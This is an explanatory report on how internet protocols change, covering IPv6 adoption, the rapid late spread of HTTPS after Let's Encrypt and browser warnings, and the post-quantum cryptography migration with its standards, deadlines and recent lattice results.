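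### Whether the transition needs to finish

Huston would call the transition complete when an internet provider can serve its customers with IPv6 alone. In 2022, Huston thought that point was getting close. In 2024, when a straight-line projection put full adoption in late 2045, Huston questioned whether anyone would need to reach it.

Huston argues that the slow spread of IPv6 is a sensible response to low demand. People now ask for an internet service by name, the DNS directs them to a nearby copy, usually one run by a large delivery company such as Cloudflare, and HTTPS verifies the server whatever its address. Neither the user nor the service needs a permanent address of its own, so IPv4 with address sharing is enough, and the companies that supply the content have no reason to pay networks extra for IPv6. Huston points to the United States, where IPv6 use stayed level from mid-2019 to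 2024 even though many websites and networks still lacked it.

Some readers of the article replied that this describes the web, and that the internet should also let any two devices connect without a large company in between. Huston shared some of their regret, but answered that nobody is in charge and that the internet is the sum of what many businesses do for their customers. The two sides are partly answering different questions, since Huston predicts what operators will pay for and the critics describe what the public loses if operators pay for nothing more.

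A more practical objection is that running both protocols requires staff to configure and secure two networks, and attackers can use whichever is weaker. Monga and Buraglio, who work at ESnet, add that dual stack hides faults, because a device falls back to IPv4 when an IPv6 connection fails, so nobody notices or repairs the fault. When ESnet helped set up an office that ran on IPv6 alone, the engineers found gaps in software, hardware and documentation. Monga and Buraglio also predict that large numbers of AI agents will overwhelm address sharing, but they offer no measurements, and agents could find services by name as people do.

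An organisation gets these savings only where it can turn IPv4 off. It can do that on networks it controls, as ESnet did with the network it uses to manage its own equipment. On the public internet, it has to wait for its slowest partners to move to IPv6. More networks will probably use only IPv6 internally and keep IPv4 at their edges for as long as enough customers or suppliers depend on it.

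## HTTPS: twenty slow years, then five fast ones

IPv6 spread slowly partly because a network gained little from it until others had it too. HTTPS, the encrypted form of web traffic, did not have this problem. Browsers supported it from the mid-1990s, so a website could switch alone and protect its visitors the same day. Yet twenty years later most page loads still used unencrypted HTTP. Nearly all of them then moved to HTTPS within about five years.

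Anyone who controls part of the network between a browser and an HTTP website, such as a café's Wi-Fi operator or an internet provider, can read or change the traffic. HTTPS encrypts the traffic, makes any changes detectable, and lets the browser check that it has reached the right server. An eavesdropper can still see how much data passes and often which site it comes from.

The browser checks the server's identity using a certificate, a file that ties the website's name to a cryptographic key. A certificate authority, an organisation that browser makers trust, signs the file after confirming that the applicant controls the name. Without certificates, an attacker on the route between the visitor and the website could pose as the website, set up an encrypted connection with the visitor, and read everything.

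### Why most sites stayed on HTTP

The early browser maker Netscape introduced HTTPS around 1994 to protect payments and passwords, according to *Let's Encrypt* (Aas, Barnes and colleagues, 2019), a paper by the founders of the free certificate authority of that name. Owners of other sites saw little to protect. *Ten Years as a Free, Open, and Automated Certificate Authority* (2025), a talk by Let's Encrypt, lists cost, manual work and this doubt as causes of low adoption.

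In 2015 the five largest certificate authorities charged an average of $178 a year for a certificate covering one domain name. The site's administrator had to create a key, send a request, prove control of the name, wait for the certificate and change the server's settings, then repeat the process when the certificate expired. Installation alone often took more than an hour. A 2013 study found that administrators had correctly configured only 45% of the certificates on HTTPS servers. Many small sites rented space from hosting companies that gave them no way to turn HTTPS on.

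Sites funded by advertising also needed their ad suppliers to support HTTPS, because browsers stop secure pages from loading insecure scripts. Site owners also worried that they would lose their place in search results if they moved. Chromium Blog's *Here’s to more HTTPS on the web!* (2016) tried to reassure them with reports from companies that had already moved.

### Page loads, sites and requests

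According to Google's measurements in *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025), about 30 to 45% of page loads in Chrome used HTTPS in 2015, depending on the operating system. The share reached 95 to 99% around 2020 and has hardly moved since.

Other ways of counting give very different results. *Measuring HTTPS Adoption on the Web* (Felt, Barnes and colleagues, 2017) combined anonymous counts from the Chrome and Firefox browsers with scans of websites. The table shows some of its results for February 2017.

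| Measure | HTTPS share |
|---|---|
| Page loads, Chrome on Windows in the United States | 63% |
| The same, plus moves within a page that change the address | 77% |
| Time those users spent looking at pages | 76% |
| About a million popular websites: HTTPS available | 40% |
| The same websites: HTTPS by default | 10% |
| Servers found by scanning IPv4 addresses: HTTPS available | 10% |

A site has HTTPS "by default" if it redirects HTTP visitors to the secure version. The shares for sites are lower than those for page loads because people spend much of their time on a few large sites, which adopted HTTPS early.

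The HTTPS share of page loads also depends on browsing habits. Felt and colleagues imagine Alice and Bob, who each search Google, an HTTPS site, and read the same nine results, all on HTTP sites. Alice opens each result in a new tab, so one of her ten page loads is secure. Bob presses the back button after each result and loads Google again, so half of his page loads are secure. Counting requests for the separate files that make up a page distorts the share in another way. If someone opens an HTTP page that needs one request and an HTTPS page that needs nine, the HTTPS share is 50% by page loads and 90% by requests.

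In Mozilla's long-running Firefox data, the share of page loads using HTTPS rises from under 30% in 2014 to just over 80% in 2024. Kerschbaumer, Braun and colleagues (2025), in *The State of https Adoption on the Web*, explain that this series undercounts HTTPS because of how it treats errors, redirects and stored pages. Their newer measurement, from 140 million Firefox users in early 2025, puts the share at about 92%.

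### What caused the rise

Several pressures overlapped, and nobody ran a trial that could separate their effects. The first was public exposure of interception. In October 2010 the programmer Eric Butler released Firesheep, a browser add-on that let anyone on an open wireless network take over the accounts of people nearby. In June 2013 newspapers began publishing Edward Snowden's documents on mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency. Felt and colleagues write that the industry's campaign for HTTPS followed publicity about tampering and surveillance.

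Twitter announced its move to HTTPS in February 2012. Facebook made HTTPS the default by July 2013 and Yahoo moved in March 2014, according to the trade site Netimperative. Facebook switched so soon after Snowden's first disclosures that it had probably begun the work before them. Gmail had switched in January 2010, before Firesheep. Exposure may explain why large sites with user accounts moved, but it didn't change most of the web. In 2014, under 30% of Firefox page loads used HTTPS.

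The evidence for search ranking is the weakest. Google's *HTTPS as a ranking signal* (August 2014) announced that secure sites would rank slightly higher, a change that affected fewer than 1% of searches. The retailer Wayfair and the news site CNET, both of which Google later quoted to reassure others, saw no meaningful change in their rankings after moving to HTTPS. The announcement may still have persuaded owners who expected Google to strengthen the signal later.

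Let's Encrypt opened to the public in December 2015, offering free certificates and automating the work of getting them. A program on the web server requests a certificate, proves that it controls the domain name, then installs and renews the certificate, with no person involved at either end. Certificates last only 90 days, which encourages administrators to automate. Free issuance and automation depended on each other, because a charity could not afford staff to check millions of requests, and a hosting company could not easily automate if it had to pay for each certificate. About 200 hosting companies added built-in support for Let's Encrypt, and some turned on HTTPS for all their customers at once. By January 2019, Let's Encrypt had issued certificates for 223 million domain names.

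Aas and colleagues followed about 141,000 sites that stayed among the million most popular from 2015 to 2019. The number without HTTPS fell from 62,142 to 20,362, while the number using Let's Encrypt rose from zero to 30,229. Let's Encrypt may have contributed less to the spread of HTTPS than those totals suggest, since three-quarters of the consistently popular sites that used it in 2019 had previously had a certificate from another authority.

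Let's Encrypt also had little direct effect on page loads. In early 2019 its certificates secured only 3.6% of the new encrypted connections made by users of Firefox's test version, although HTTPS page loads had roughly doubled since Let's Encrypt launched. Large sites, which mostly bought certificates elsewhere, must account for most of that increase. Let's Encrypt mattered most for the many small sites. It probably also made it easier for browser makers to press all sites to adopt HTTPS, because owners could no longer object to the price.

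Browser makers began by limiting new features to secure pages. Chrome stopped giving a user's location to HTTP pages in 2016, and only HTTPS sites could use service workers, which let a page work offline. Felt and colleagues, who worked on the browsers, attribute the growth of HTTPS among top sites partly to demand for such features, but they did not test this.

The evidence for warnings is better. Google (2016) announced that Chrome would label HTTP pages "not secure", reasoning that people do not notice a missing "secure" icon. It planned to add the label in stages because people stop noticing warnings that appear too often. In January 2017 the label appeared on HTTP pages that asked for passwords or card numbers. By late April, the share of desktop page visits that went to such pages had fallen by 23%, according to Google's *Next Steps Toward More Connection Security* (2017).

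Some of that fall would have happened anyway. Google's *A milestone for Chrome security* (2018) reports that between the 2016 announcement and July 2018, the HTTPS share of Chrome traffic rose from 42% to 76% on Android and from 67% to 85% on ChromeOS, Google's laptop operating system. The unencrypted share shrank by about 10% every three months. Pages that triggered the warning declined roughly twice as fast, though pages with passwords had other reasons to switch first.

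Chrome began to label every HTTP page "Not secure" in July 2018, after most of the rise in HTTPS use had happened. In 2015 the same label would have appeared on more than half of all page loads, and people would soon have ignored it. Browser makers could use stronger warnings only as HTTP became rarer, and each warning gave the remaining sites another reason to switch.

### The last few percent

The largest group of remaining HTTP page loads goes to private addresses, such as the settings page of a home router. Millions of routers use the address 192.168.0.1, so no certificate authority can confirm who owns it or issue a certificate for it. Leaving out private addresses raises the HTTPS share in Chrome from 84% to nearly 97% on Linux and from 95% to 98% on Windows. Some manufacturers have worked around this. AVM gives each of its Fritz!Box routers a unique public name and obtains a certificate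 for it, but an older device can do the same only if its maker still updates the software.

In Firefox, private addresses made up 5.5% of page loads in early 2025 and insecure public sites 2.4%. National HTTPS figures range from 98% in Denmark to 51% in Sudan. ISRG (2025), the nonprofit that runs Let's Encrypt, says it knows little about the remaining HTTP traffic apart from the part that goes to private sites. Thompson and colleagues found that many public sites use HTTP only briefly before redirecting to HTTPS, so visitors never see a warning. The sites' owners could usually fix this easily but had not paid attention to it.

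These few percent matter more than their size suggests. HTTPS protects each page load separately, so an attacker needs only one insecure load to send someone to a malicious page.

Few people will change their browser's settings to deal with this risk. Since 2020, Firefox has offered a strict mode that asks before opening any HTTP page, but Mozilla reports that under 1% of users turn it on. In March 2025, Firefox began trying HTTPS first for everyone, falling back to HTTP without a warning if HTTPS fails. Mozilla's early data suggested that HTTPS requests rose by at least 1.5%.

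Google went further in October 2025, announcing that Chrome 154, due a year later, would ask permission before opening any public site without HTTPS. It first made the change for over a billion users of an optional protection mode. DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues (2026), in *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections*, confirmed on 21 October 2026 that it was on by default for all users. The old label appeared only after the browser had made the insecure connection, while the new prompt appears before. Chrome doesn't ask about private addresses, and it asks again about a public site only if the user hasn't visited it for at least two weeks.

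*Chrome puts insecure sites behind a permission prompt* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives early data showing that nearly 95% of desktop users see no such warning in a given week, and under 1% see three or more. Google has avoided flooding people with warnings, but these figures do not measure how many sites moved to HTTPS because of the change. By the time Google announced the change in October 2025, it had contacted some of the companies responsible for the most HTTP page loads and expected them to be able to move before version 154. Some of the effect therefore probably came before the launch. Google is now using the same kind of pressure for post-quantum cryptography. *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (Google, 2026) announced full-page warnings from March 2027 for certificates from authorities that use one older type of key.

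### How much sooner it could have happened

Let's Encrypt needed no new cryptography, and its founders opened the service less than four years after starting work in 2012. Running it cost about $3 million in 2018, a small sum for a service that hundreds of millions of sites could use. A similar group could have started several years earlier.

It would still have needed the cooperation of an established authority. Browsers accepted Let's Encrypt's certificates at once because IdenTrust, an authority they already trusted, vouched for them. DANE, a rival method that publishes information about a site's key in DNS records signed with DNSSEC, came out three years before Let's Encrypt and was also free. But browser makers had to add support for it first, and they had no reason to while hardly any sites used it. As of 2019, no major browser supported DANE.

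Other obstacles would have slowed an earlier campaign. Older browsers, including Internet Explorer on Windows XP, did not send a site's name when they opened an encrypted connection, so a hosting company generally needed a separate IPv4 address for each HTTPS site. Advertising was not ready either, since the share of Google's advertising traffic that used HTTPS rose sharply only between 2013 and 2016. Free certificates in 2008 could have helped many small sites that carried no ads, but large publishers would probably have waited.

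HTTPS took about 26 years to deploy, counting from Netscape's start in 1994. But Netscape set out to protect payments and passwords, and Google called for "HTTPS everywhere" only in 2014. Near-complete coverage of Chrome page loads took about six years after that call. If the threat arrived with Firesheep in 2010, a six-year effort had to start by 2004 to finish in time. The old browsers and the advertising would probably have made an effort begun then take longer, but it could still have removed several of the roughly ten years of exposure after 2010.

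## Post-quantum cryptography: fast for encryption, slow for signatures

A large quantum computer would break both the key establishment that HTTPS uses to protect a connection and the digital signatures that servers use to prove their identity. Post-quantum cryptography (PQC) replaces both with versions based on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly, even with a quantum computer. Most web users got the new key establishment within about three years, through software updates they never noticed, but public websites still use the old signatures.

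### Why a quantum computer would break today's methods

In RSA, a method from the 1970s that many certificates still use, the public key contains the product of two large prime numbers. Anyone who finds the primes can work out the private key. A computer can multiply the primes almost instantly, but no ordinary computer can recover them from the product in a reasonable time.

In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor published a quantum algorithm that finds them. It works by discovering how often a sequence repeats. To factor 15, for example, take the powers of 7 and keep only the remainder after dividing by 15:

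7, 4, 13, 1, 7, 4, 13, 1, …

The sequence repeats every four steps. Half of four is two, so the next step is to calculate 7², which is 49. The numbers on either side of 49 are 48, which shares the factor 3 with 15, and 50, which shares the factor 5, so 15 = 3 × 5. A typical RSA number has 617 digits, and its sequence can be far too long for an ordinary computer to follow to the point where it repeats. A quantum computer can find how often the sequence repeats without listing it. A version of the same algorithm breaks elliptic-curve cryptography, which relies on a different one-way calculation. According to Cloudflare, 15 was the largest number anyone had factored on a quantum computer without cheating as of October 2025, though the company considers that record a poor measure of progress.

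The usual elliptic-curve method for key establishment is X25519. The browser and the server each choose a secret number, calculate a public value from it, and send that value to the other. Each then combines its own secret with the other's public value to get the same key. An eavesdropper sees both public values but cannot calculate either secret from them. In a "harvest now, decrypt later" attack, the eavesdropper stores the public values and the encrypted traffic until a quantum computer can calculate one of the secrets and, from it, the key.

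The cipher that encrypts the traffic once both sides have the key does not need to change. A known quantum attack would weaken such ciphers in theory, but Cloudflare judges the attack impractical.

The new methods run on ordinary computers. The main ones are based on lattices and rely on a problem that resembles school algebra, where you solve equations for the unknowns. This is easy with enough exact equations. But nobody knows a fast way to do it when there are hundreds of unknowns, each equation contains a small random error, and the arithmetic wraps round like the hours on a clock.

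### NIST's selection

NIST invited proposals in 2016 and received 82. Cryptographers around the world then tried to break one another's designs over three rounds, and in 2022 NIST chose four to standardise. It published standards for three of them in August 2024 and has since added a backup for key establishment.

| Method | Purpose | Mathematical basis | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| ML-KEM | Key establishment | Lattices | Standard since August 2024 |
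| ML-DSA | Signatures | Lattices | Standard since August 2024 |
| SLH-DSA | Signatures | Hash functions, which compute short fingerprints of data | Standard since August 2024 |
| FN-DSA | Signatures | Lattices | Chosen in 2022, unfinished in October 2025 |
| HQC | Key establishment | Error-correcting codes | Chosen as a backup in March 2025 |

Three of the five depend on lattices, so one mathematical breakthrough could weaken all three. HQC is a hedge against that, but even its smallest version sends about 7 kilobytes (kB), more than twice as much as the largest version of ML-KEM.

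NIST also opened a second competition, for signatures that are smaller or don't use lattices. It accepted 40 designs in 2023, and by February 2024 cryptographers had completely broken ten of them. Fourteen went on to a second round, which ended in May 2026, according to Encryption Consulting, a security firm. Cloudflare thinks none of them is likely to become a standard before 2028. The competitions take years because cryptographers trust a method only after many people have tried and failed to break it.

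### SIKE and the risk of adopting too early

SIKE was a candidate for key establishment with very small keys. Google and Cloudflare tried it on real connections in an experiment that began in 2018. It survived more than four years of public examination, and in July 2022 NIST kept it for a further round as a possible backup. Later that month, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven published an attack that recovered a SIKE key in about an hour on one ordinary processor core. The same year, another attack broke Rainbow, a candidate for signatures, in a weekend on a laptop.

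A company that had relied on SIKE alone would have been worse off than one that had done nothing. Once SIKE was broken in 2022, anyone who had recorded the company's traffic could have read it, whereas traffic encrypted with the old method stays secret until someone can break that method.

The 2018 experiment did not expose anyone in this way, because Google and Cloudflare used SIKE in a *hybrid* with X25519. In a hybrid, the two computers run both an old and a new method and derive the encryption key from both results, so an attacker has to break both. Browsers still use hybrids, now with X25519 and ML-KEM. X25519 adds 64 bytes to roughly 2,300, which is less than 3% of the data exchanged.

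Hybrids also protect against programming mistakes. Many implementations of an early version of ML-KEM, including Cloudflare's, leaked information through the time their calculations took. This flaw, called KyberSlash, did not affect web connections. A similar flaw could, but an attacker would still have to break X25519.

If someone breaks ML-KEM, recorded traffic protected by a hybrid is only as safe as X25519 alone, which a quantum computer would defeat. The fallback also works only if X25519 withstands attacks from ordinary computers, and Anthropic (2026) disclosed in December that researchers testing AI models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography now in use.

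The other safeguard is a design that lets engineers replace one method with another, which DigiCert (2026), a certificate authority, calls "crypto-agility". HTTPS already has this for key establishment, because the browser lists the methods it supports and the server picks one. This let Cloudflare move from its 2018 candidates to an early form of ML-KEM in 2022 and to the final version in 2024, while older browsers kept using X25519.

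In April 2024 the cryptographer Yilei Chen announced a quantum algorithm for lattice problems close to those behind ML-KEM, and experts took ten days to find the error in it. In *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, Schneier (2026) was surprised that the US National Security Agency called for an immediate move to post-quantum algorithms, because they are all relatively new. NIST (2026) reviewed new results on lattices from Anthropic and remained confident in its standards. Schneier's caution is a better reason to use hybrids than to wait, because a hybrid is normally no less secure than the old method alone, even if its new half is broken.

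Early testing was still useful, despite SIKE's failure. In the 2018 experiment, Google and Cloudflare found that another candidate, with larger keys, broke a small but significant share of connections. The browser's opening message had almost always fitted into one packet, and some network equipment could not handle a longer message. If Google and Cloudflare had waited for the final standards, they would have discovered the problem six years later.

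### How most web traffic changed unnoticed

Cloudflare publishes the share of its human traffic that uses post-quantum key establishment. The April 2026 figure is from Cloudflare (2026), and the latest figure is from GeekRadar's *Cloudflare is speeding up its post-quantum upgrade. Website identity is next* (2026).

| Date | Share of human traffic to Cloudflare |
|---|---|
| Early 2024 | 1.8% |
| October 2025 | Just over 50% |
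| April 2026 | Over 65% |
| December 2026 | 73% |

The share rose by about two and a half percentage points a month until October 2025 and by nearly three a month over the following winter, but it has risen by only about one a month since April 2026. Apple's rollout from late 2025 probably explains the faster rise that winter. The slowdown suggests that many of the remaining users have old devices or software they seldom update.

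Post-quantum key establishment reached half of this traffic about nine years after NIST's 2016 call and fourteen months after the final standard, so much of the work had taken place before the standard existed.

A few companies could make the change because they controlled both ends of so many connections. Cloudflare turned the new method on for nearly all its customers' sites in 2022, and Google did so for most of its own servers in 2023. Most visitors' connections didn't use it until their browsers supported it too, but servers and browsers could add support independently because a connection falls back to the old method if either end lacks the new one. Chrome on Android and Firefox on desktop added support in November 2024, after desktop Chrome, and OpenSSL, a software library that many servers use, added it in April 2025. Users didn't notice the change because ML-KEM usually needs less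 computation than X25519. However, it sends more data, which made the opening exchange of a connection about 4% slower in Chrome's measurements.

The rollout also took work that users didn't see. Chrome's staff had to contact the makers of equipment that rejected the longer opening message, and Cloudflare estimates that Chrome could have begun its rollout five years earlier without this problem. In 2023 Cloudflare asked all its engineering teams to stop other work and upgrade the connections inside its network. Many teams found that a routine software update had already upgraded theirs, but checking could take a long time.

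The 73% doesn't include the second connection, over which Cloudflare fetches pages from its customers' own servers. In October 2025, 3.7% of those servers supported the new method, up from 0.5% in 2023. An eavesdropper on the second connection may therefore still be able to record traffic for later decryption, even when the visit counts as protected in the 73%.

### Why signatures take longer

Post-quantum signatures are much bigger than the ones they replace. A common elliptic-curve signature takes 64 bytes, while an ML-DSA signature takes 2,420 and its public key another 1,312. A first visit to a website can involve five signatures. One authority signs the certificate of a second authority, the second signs the website's certificate, and the website signs the connection itself. Two public logs, which exist so that people can spot wrongly issued certificates, also sign receipts for the website's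 certificate. The server sends two public keys as well, so with ML-DSA the total is:

5 × 2,420 + 2 × 1,312 = 14,724 bytes, or about 15 kB

Cloudflare estimated that even 9 kB of extra data would slow the opening exchange by about 15%, above Chrome's limit of 10%. Some software and network equipment also rejects certificate data larger than 10 kB. Researchers at Amazon object that the delay hardly matters on connections that carry hundreds of kilobytes. But only 15.5% of connections to Cloudflare over QUIC, a newer protocol common in browsers, carry more than 100 kB. On most new QUIC connections, ML-DSA would more than double the amount of data.

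Post-quantum signatures would slow websites down immediately, but website owners would gain nothing from them until someone can forge the old signatures. Cloudflare therefore expects most owners to leave post-quantum signatures off unless they are nearly as fast as the old ones. The alternatives to ML-DSA don't yet solve this problem. SLH-DSA performs worse. FN-DSA would reduce the extra data to about 7 kB if websites kept ML-DSA for signing the connection, but it is hard to write software that creates FN-DSA signatures without leaking the private key.

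Cloudflare and Chrome are working on a different solution, *Merkle Tree Certificates*, in which an authority signs a large batch of certificates at once. The authority computes a fingerprint of each certificate, then a fingerprint of each pair of fingerprints, and so on until a single one remains at the top of the tree, and signs only that one. To show that its certificate belongs to the batch, a website sends the neighbouring fingerprint at each level, and the browser recalculates the top. A batch of a million certificates has about 20 levels, so with 32-byte fingerprints the proof takes about 640 bytes. The browser downloads the signed top separately and reuses it for many sites. If it does not have the right one, the website has to send the large signatures.

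Certificate authorities also have to change before websites can. They keep their signing keys in special hardware, and the hardware makers have to add the new signature methods and get the result audited. The industry body that sets the rules for certificates has to allow the new methods, and each browser maker has to accept the authorities that issue the new certificates. A website then needs both a new certificate and an old one for browsers that can't read the new one. Many servers support this, but someone has to change their settings. Engineers also spent almost a year on two choices about ML-DSA, including the format for storing private keys, and in October 2025 the draft for hybrid signatures still had 18 variants.

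### Long-lived devices and downgrade attacks

Many devices check a signature on their own software when they start or install an update. The public key for that check, or a fingerprint of it, may be stored in a part of the chip, known as a *hardware root of trust*, that nobody can alter after manufacture. This stops an attacker from replacing the key, but it also stops the manufacturer. If the chip accepts only older signatures that a quantum computer could forge, an attacker with such a computer could sign malicious software that the device would install as a genuine update.

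The only complete remedy may be a new device, so the lead time includes the life of the old ones. If a manufacturer sold machines with an old key until 2030 and each lasted fifteen years, the last would leave service in 2045, however quickly websites and browsers had moved. Help Net Security's *Cloudflare moves up its post-quantum deadline* lists cars, utilities, satellites and consumer electronics as the fields with the most equipment that is hard to update or replace. Sharon Goldberg of Cloudflare suggested sending such equipment's traffic through a tunnel with post-quantum protection. This could protect the traffic, but the device would still use its old key to check new software.

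Adding post-quantum signatures does not protect anyone who still accepts the old ones. Suppose a bank has a post-quantum certificate, and an attacker with a quantum computer intercepts a customer's connection. The attacker poses as the bank's server, pretends to have only an old-style certificate, and presents a forged one. If the browser still accepts such certificates, it connects to the attacker even though the bank has a new one. This *downgrade attack* remains possible until browsers refuse the old signatures. It does not help "harvest now, decrypt later" attackers, because it cannot be done just by recording traffic.

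Turning off the old signatures is harder than adding new ones. A browser that refused them today would lose access to the public web, and a website that dropped them would lose every visitor with an older browser. Cloudflare proposes a way for a website to tell browsers to require post-quantum security, modelled on an existing rule that makes them require HTTPS. A browser would normally receive this instruction on its first visit, so that visit could remain exposed. A company that has turned off the old methods in its own systems also has to replace the passwords and access codes that those systems may have revealed.

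### Progress by December 2026

MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government, found in October 2026 that suppliers were already shipping post-quantum key establishment but that signatures lagged, according to *MITRE PQC Capability Development Report* (Ivezic, 2026). The US cybersecurity agency CISA lists browsers, web servers, cloud services and chat software among the product types with widely available post-quantum cryptography (PQC), according to PQShield's *CISA helps identify product categories ready for transition to PQC*. But CISA notes that these products often protect data without yet using PQC for every signature.

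Large organisations also have to find out where they use cryptography, much as agencies had to list their systems before the Year 2000 repair. GAO's *Quantum Computing* (2026) assessed 24 US agencies on three kinds of preparation, including listing their cryptography and estimating the cost of replacing it. None had fully done all three. GAO issued a confidential version in September 2025, so some agencies may have made progress since. Cloudflare warns against treating the list as a goal in itself and advises organisations to upgrade the easy cases as soon as they find them.

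In April 2026, Cloudflare planned to deploy post-quantum signatures over three years. It aimed to support ML-DSA on connections to its customers' servers by mid-2026 and Merkle Tree Certificates for visitors by mid-2027. Its security service for company networks would follow in early 2028, and everything else in 2029. In December, Cloudflare (2026) moved the final date up from 2029 to 2027.

Cloudflare now aims to be ready to issue the new certificates, free of charge, by the end of March 2027. It has completed a trial with Chrome. Zorz (2026), in *Post-quantum website certificates from Cloudflare are scheduled for early 2027*, reports that Cloudflare has also applied to four root programs, which companies such as browser makers use to decide which authorities to trust. Chrome will not accept the certificates for ordinary browsing until it approves Cloudflare. The 2027 deadline also covers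 only Cloudflare's own products and infrastructure, so its customers will still have to upgrade the servers they run themselves.

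## How the expected date of the cryptographic threat moved

Like Cloudflare, other companies and the US government brought their deadlines forward in 2026. In the spring, researchers sharply reduced their estimates of how powerful a quantum computer would need to be to break today's cryptography. AI companies then found weaknesses in some of that cryptography using a method that the earlier deadlines did not account for.

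### How large a quantum computer would have to be

The basic unit of a quantum computer is the *qubit*. Physical qubits are so error-prone that engineers must combine many of them into one reliable "logical" qubit. The size of a code-breaking machine therefore depends on how many logical qubits the attack needs and how many physical qubits make up each logical one. Researchers can reduce both numbers through theoretical work alone.

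*How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours using 20 million noisy qubits* (Gidney and Ekerå, 2019) set the estimate that planners used for years. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits* (Gidney, 2025) cut the estimated number of qubits twentyfold. In March 2026, estimates for 256-bit elliptic curves came from two groups, one at Google and one at Oratomic, a start-up that plans to build quantum computers out of single atoms.

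| Estimate | What it would break | Physical qubits | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | RSA-2048 | 20 million | 8 hours |
| Gidney, 2025 | RSA-2048 | Under 1 million | Under a week |
| Google, March 2026 | 256-bit elliptic curve | Under 500,000 | Minutes |
| Oratomic, March 2026 | 256-bit elliptic curve | 26,000 | A few days |

The two RSA estimates assume the same kind of hardware with the same error rate. Much of the reduction in qubits comes from running the attack for longer. The older attack uses 20 million qubits for 8 hours, or 160 million qubit-hours, and the newer one uses a million qubits for a week, or 168 million. An attacker would accept the longer run because building a large machine is the hard part.

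The two elliptic-curve estimates differ mainly because they assume different hardware. Google assumed superconducting circuits, which are fast but fixed in place. Oratomic assumed atoms, which are slower, but its machine can move them next to one another. This allows a kind of error correction that needs far fewer spare qubits. Oratomic estimated that its machine would take ten to a hundred times longer to break RSA-2048 than the elliptic curve. Google withheld the details of its attack and published a cryptographic proof that it had one of the stated size, so outsiders can check the claim but can't study the attack for ways to make it smaller.

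Nobody had built a machine of any of these sizes. The expected date moved because estimates of the required size fell, so someone who followed only hardware progress would have missed most of the change.

Experts' estimates also rose in the Global Risk Institute's yearly surveys. They put the chance of a code-breaking quantum computer within ten years at 17–31% in 2023, 19–34% in 2024 and 28–49% in 2025. Part of the rise comes from the ten-year window ending a year later in each survey. The 2025 panel put the chance within fifteen years at 51–70%, so each extra year added four to five percentage points on average. From 2024 to 2025, the low figure rose by nine points and the high figure by fifteen, so about half the rise or more must come from experts changing their minds or from changes to the panel. All three surveys predate the March 2026 estimates.

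### The deadlines

For several years the date in US policy was 2035. The table shows how that changed in 2026. *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) is the source for Google's date, and *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) is the source for the dates in President Trump's executive order.

| Set in | Set by | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| May 2022 | White House, National Security Memorandum 10 | Remove as much of the quantum risk as feasible by 2035 |
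| March 2026 | Google | 2029 |
| April 2026 | Cloudflare | 2029 for all its products |
| June 2026 | White House, Executive Order 14409 | Most important federal systems: key establishment by the end of 2030, signatures by the end of 2031. Everything else by 2035 |
| December 2026 | Cloudflare | 2027 |
| December 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI | First half of 2027 for their own systems, critical ones sooner |

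These dates are deadlines for finishing the work, not forecasts. Google can aim for 2029 without expecting a quantum computer that year, because finishing late would be much worse for it than finishing early. Companies can also set earlier dates than governments because they mostly control the systems involved.

The change matters most to organisations with long lead times. If an organisation needs ten years to migrate and treats the target as the date the threat arrives, moving the target from 2035 to 2029 moves its latest safe start from 2025 to 2019, five years before NIST published the first standards. An organisation that correctly calculated its latest start from the 2035 target, and waited until then, would be six years late under the 2029 target.

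The executive order also requires a faster migration than the 10 to 20 years that NIST considers normal. Counting from August 2024, the order allows a little over six years for key establishment in the most important systems and a little over seven for signatures. Agencies may be able to meet these deadlines by putting those systems first, as they did before 2000. The 2035 date for everything else allows about eleven years, at the fast end of NIST's range.

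### The lattice results of 30 November

All these deadlines assume that the new methods are safe. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published mathematical results, found by unreleased versions of its Claude models, about the lattices that most of the new standards depend on. The company had shared them two weeks earlier with several outside cryptographers, who gave their view in the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026).

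Lattice methods use large tables of numbers. In a *structured* lattice, the numbers follow a pattern, so a computer can store a few of them and work out the rest. ML-KEM and ML-DSA use structured lattices for smaller keys and faster calculations. Cryptographers had worried that an attacker might exploit the pattern, and Anthropic's main result is a quantum algorithm that exploits it. Anthropic reported no better quantum attack on mainstream methods with unstructured lattices, and no better attack with ordinary computers on either kind. Some of its other results strengthen the case for unstructured lattices.

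The algorithm does not threaten the standards at present because its advantage appears only at enormous sizes. Let *n* be the size of each structured block. When the number of blocks is fixed, and leaving out smaller factors, the running time grows as

*n* to the power *c* × log₂ *n*, which equals 2 to the power *c* × (log₂ *n*)²

where *c* is some constant. ML-KEM has *n* = 256, and log₂ 256 is 8, so the attack takes about 2 to the power 64*c*. The review group estimates that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations would fall far short of the cost of breaking the smallest version. On this simplified formula, *c* must be more than about 16.

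Such an algorithm can still be important. Suppose, for example, that *c* is 16 and an older attack takes 2 to the power *n*/2.

| Block size *n* | Older attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2¹²⁸ | 2¹⁰²⁴ |
| 4,096 | 2²⁰⁴⁸ | 2²³⁰⁴ |
| 8,192 | 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ | 2²⁷⁰⁴ |

The new attack overtakes the older one between the last two rows, where neither is feasible. ML-KEM and ML-DSA use far smaller sizes. Their stronger versions keep *n* at 256 and add more blocks, which makes the new attack require much more computation. In this example, cryptographers would have to reduce *c* from 16 to below 2 before the new attack beat the older one at the size people use. Even then, it would need a very large quantum computer.

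The review group thinks it is reasonable to expect improvements soon, but does not know whether they will make the actual standards easier to break. It also mentions a separate attack that runs on ordinary computers and is slightly faster than exponential. That attack uses OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long certain logic problems must take to solve. Two results have therefore weakened the theory behind structured lattices within a short time, though neither has made a practical attack possible.

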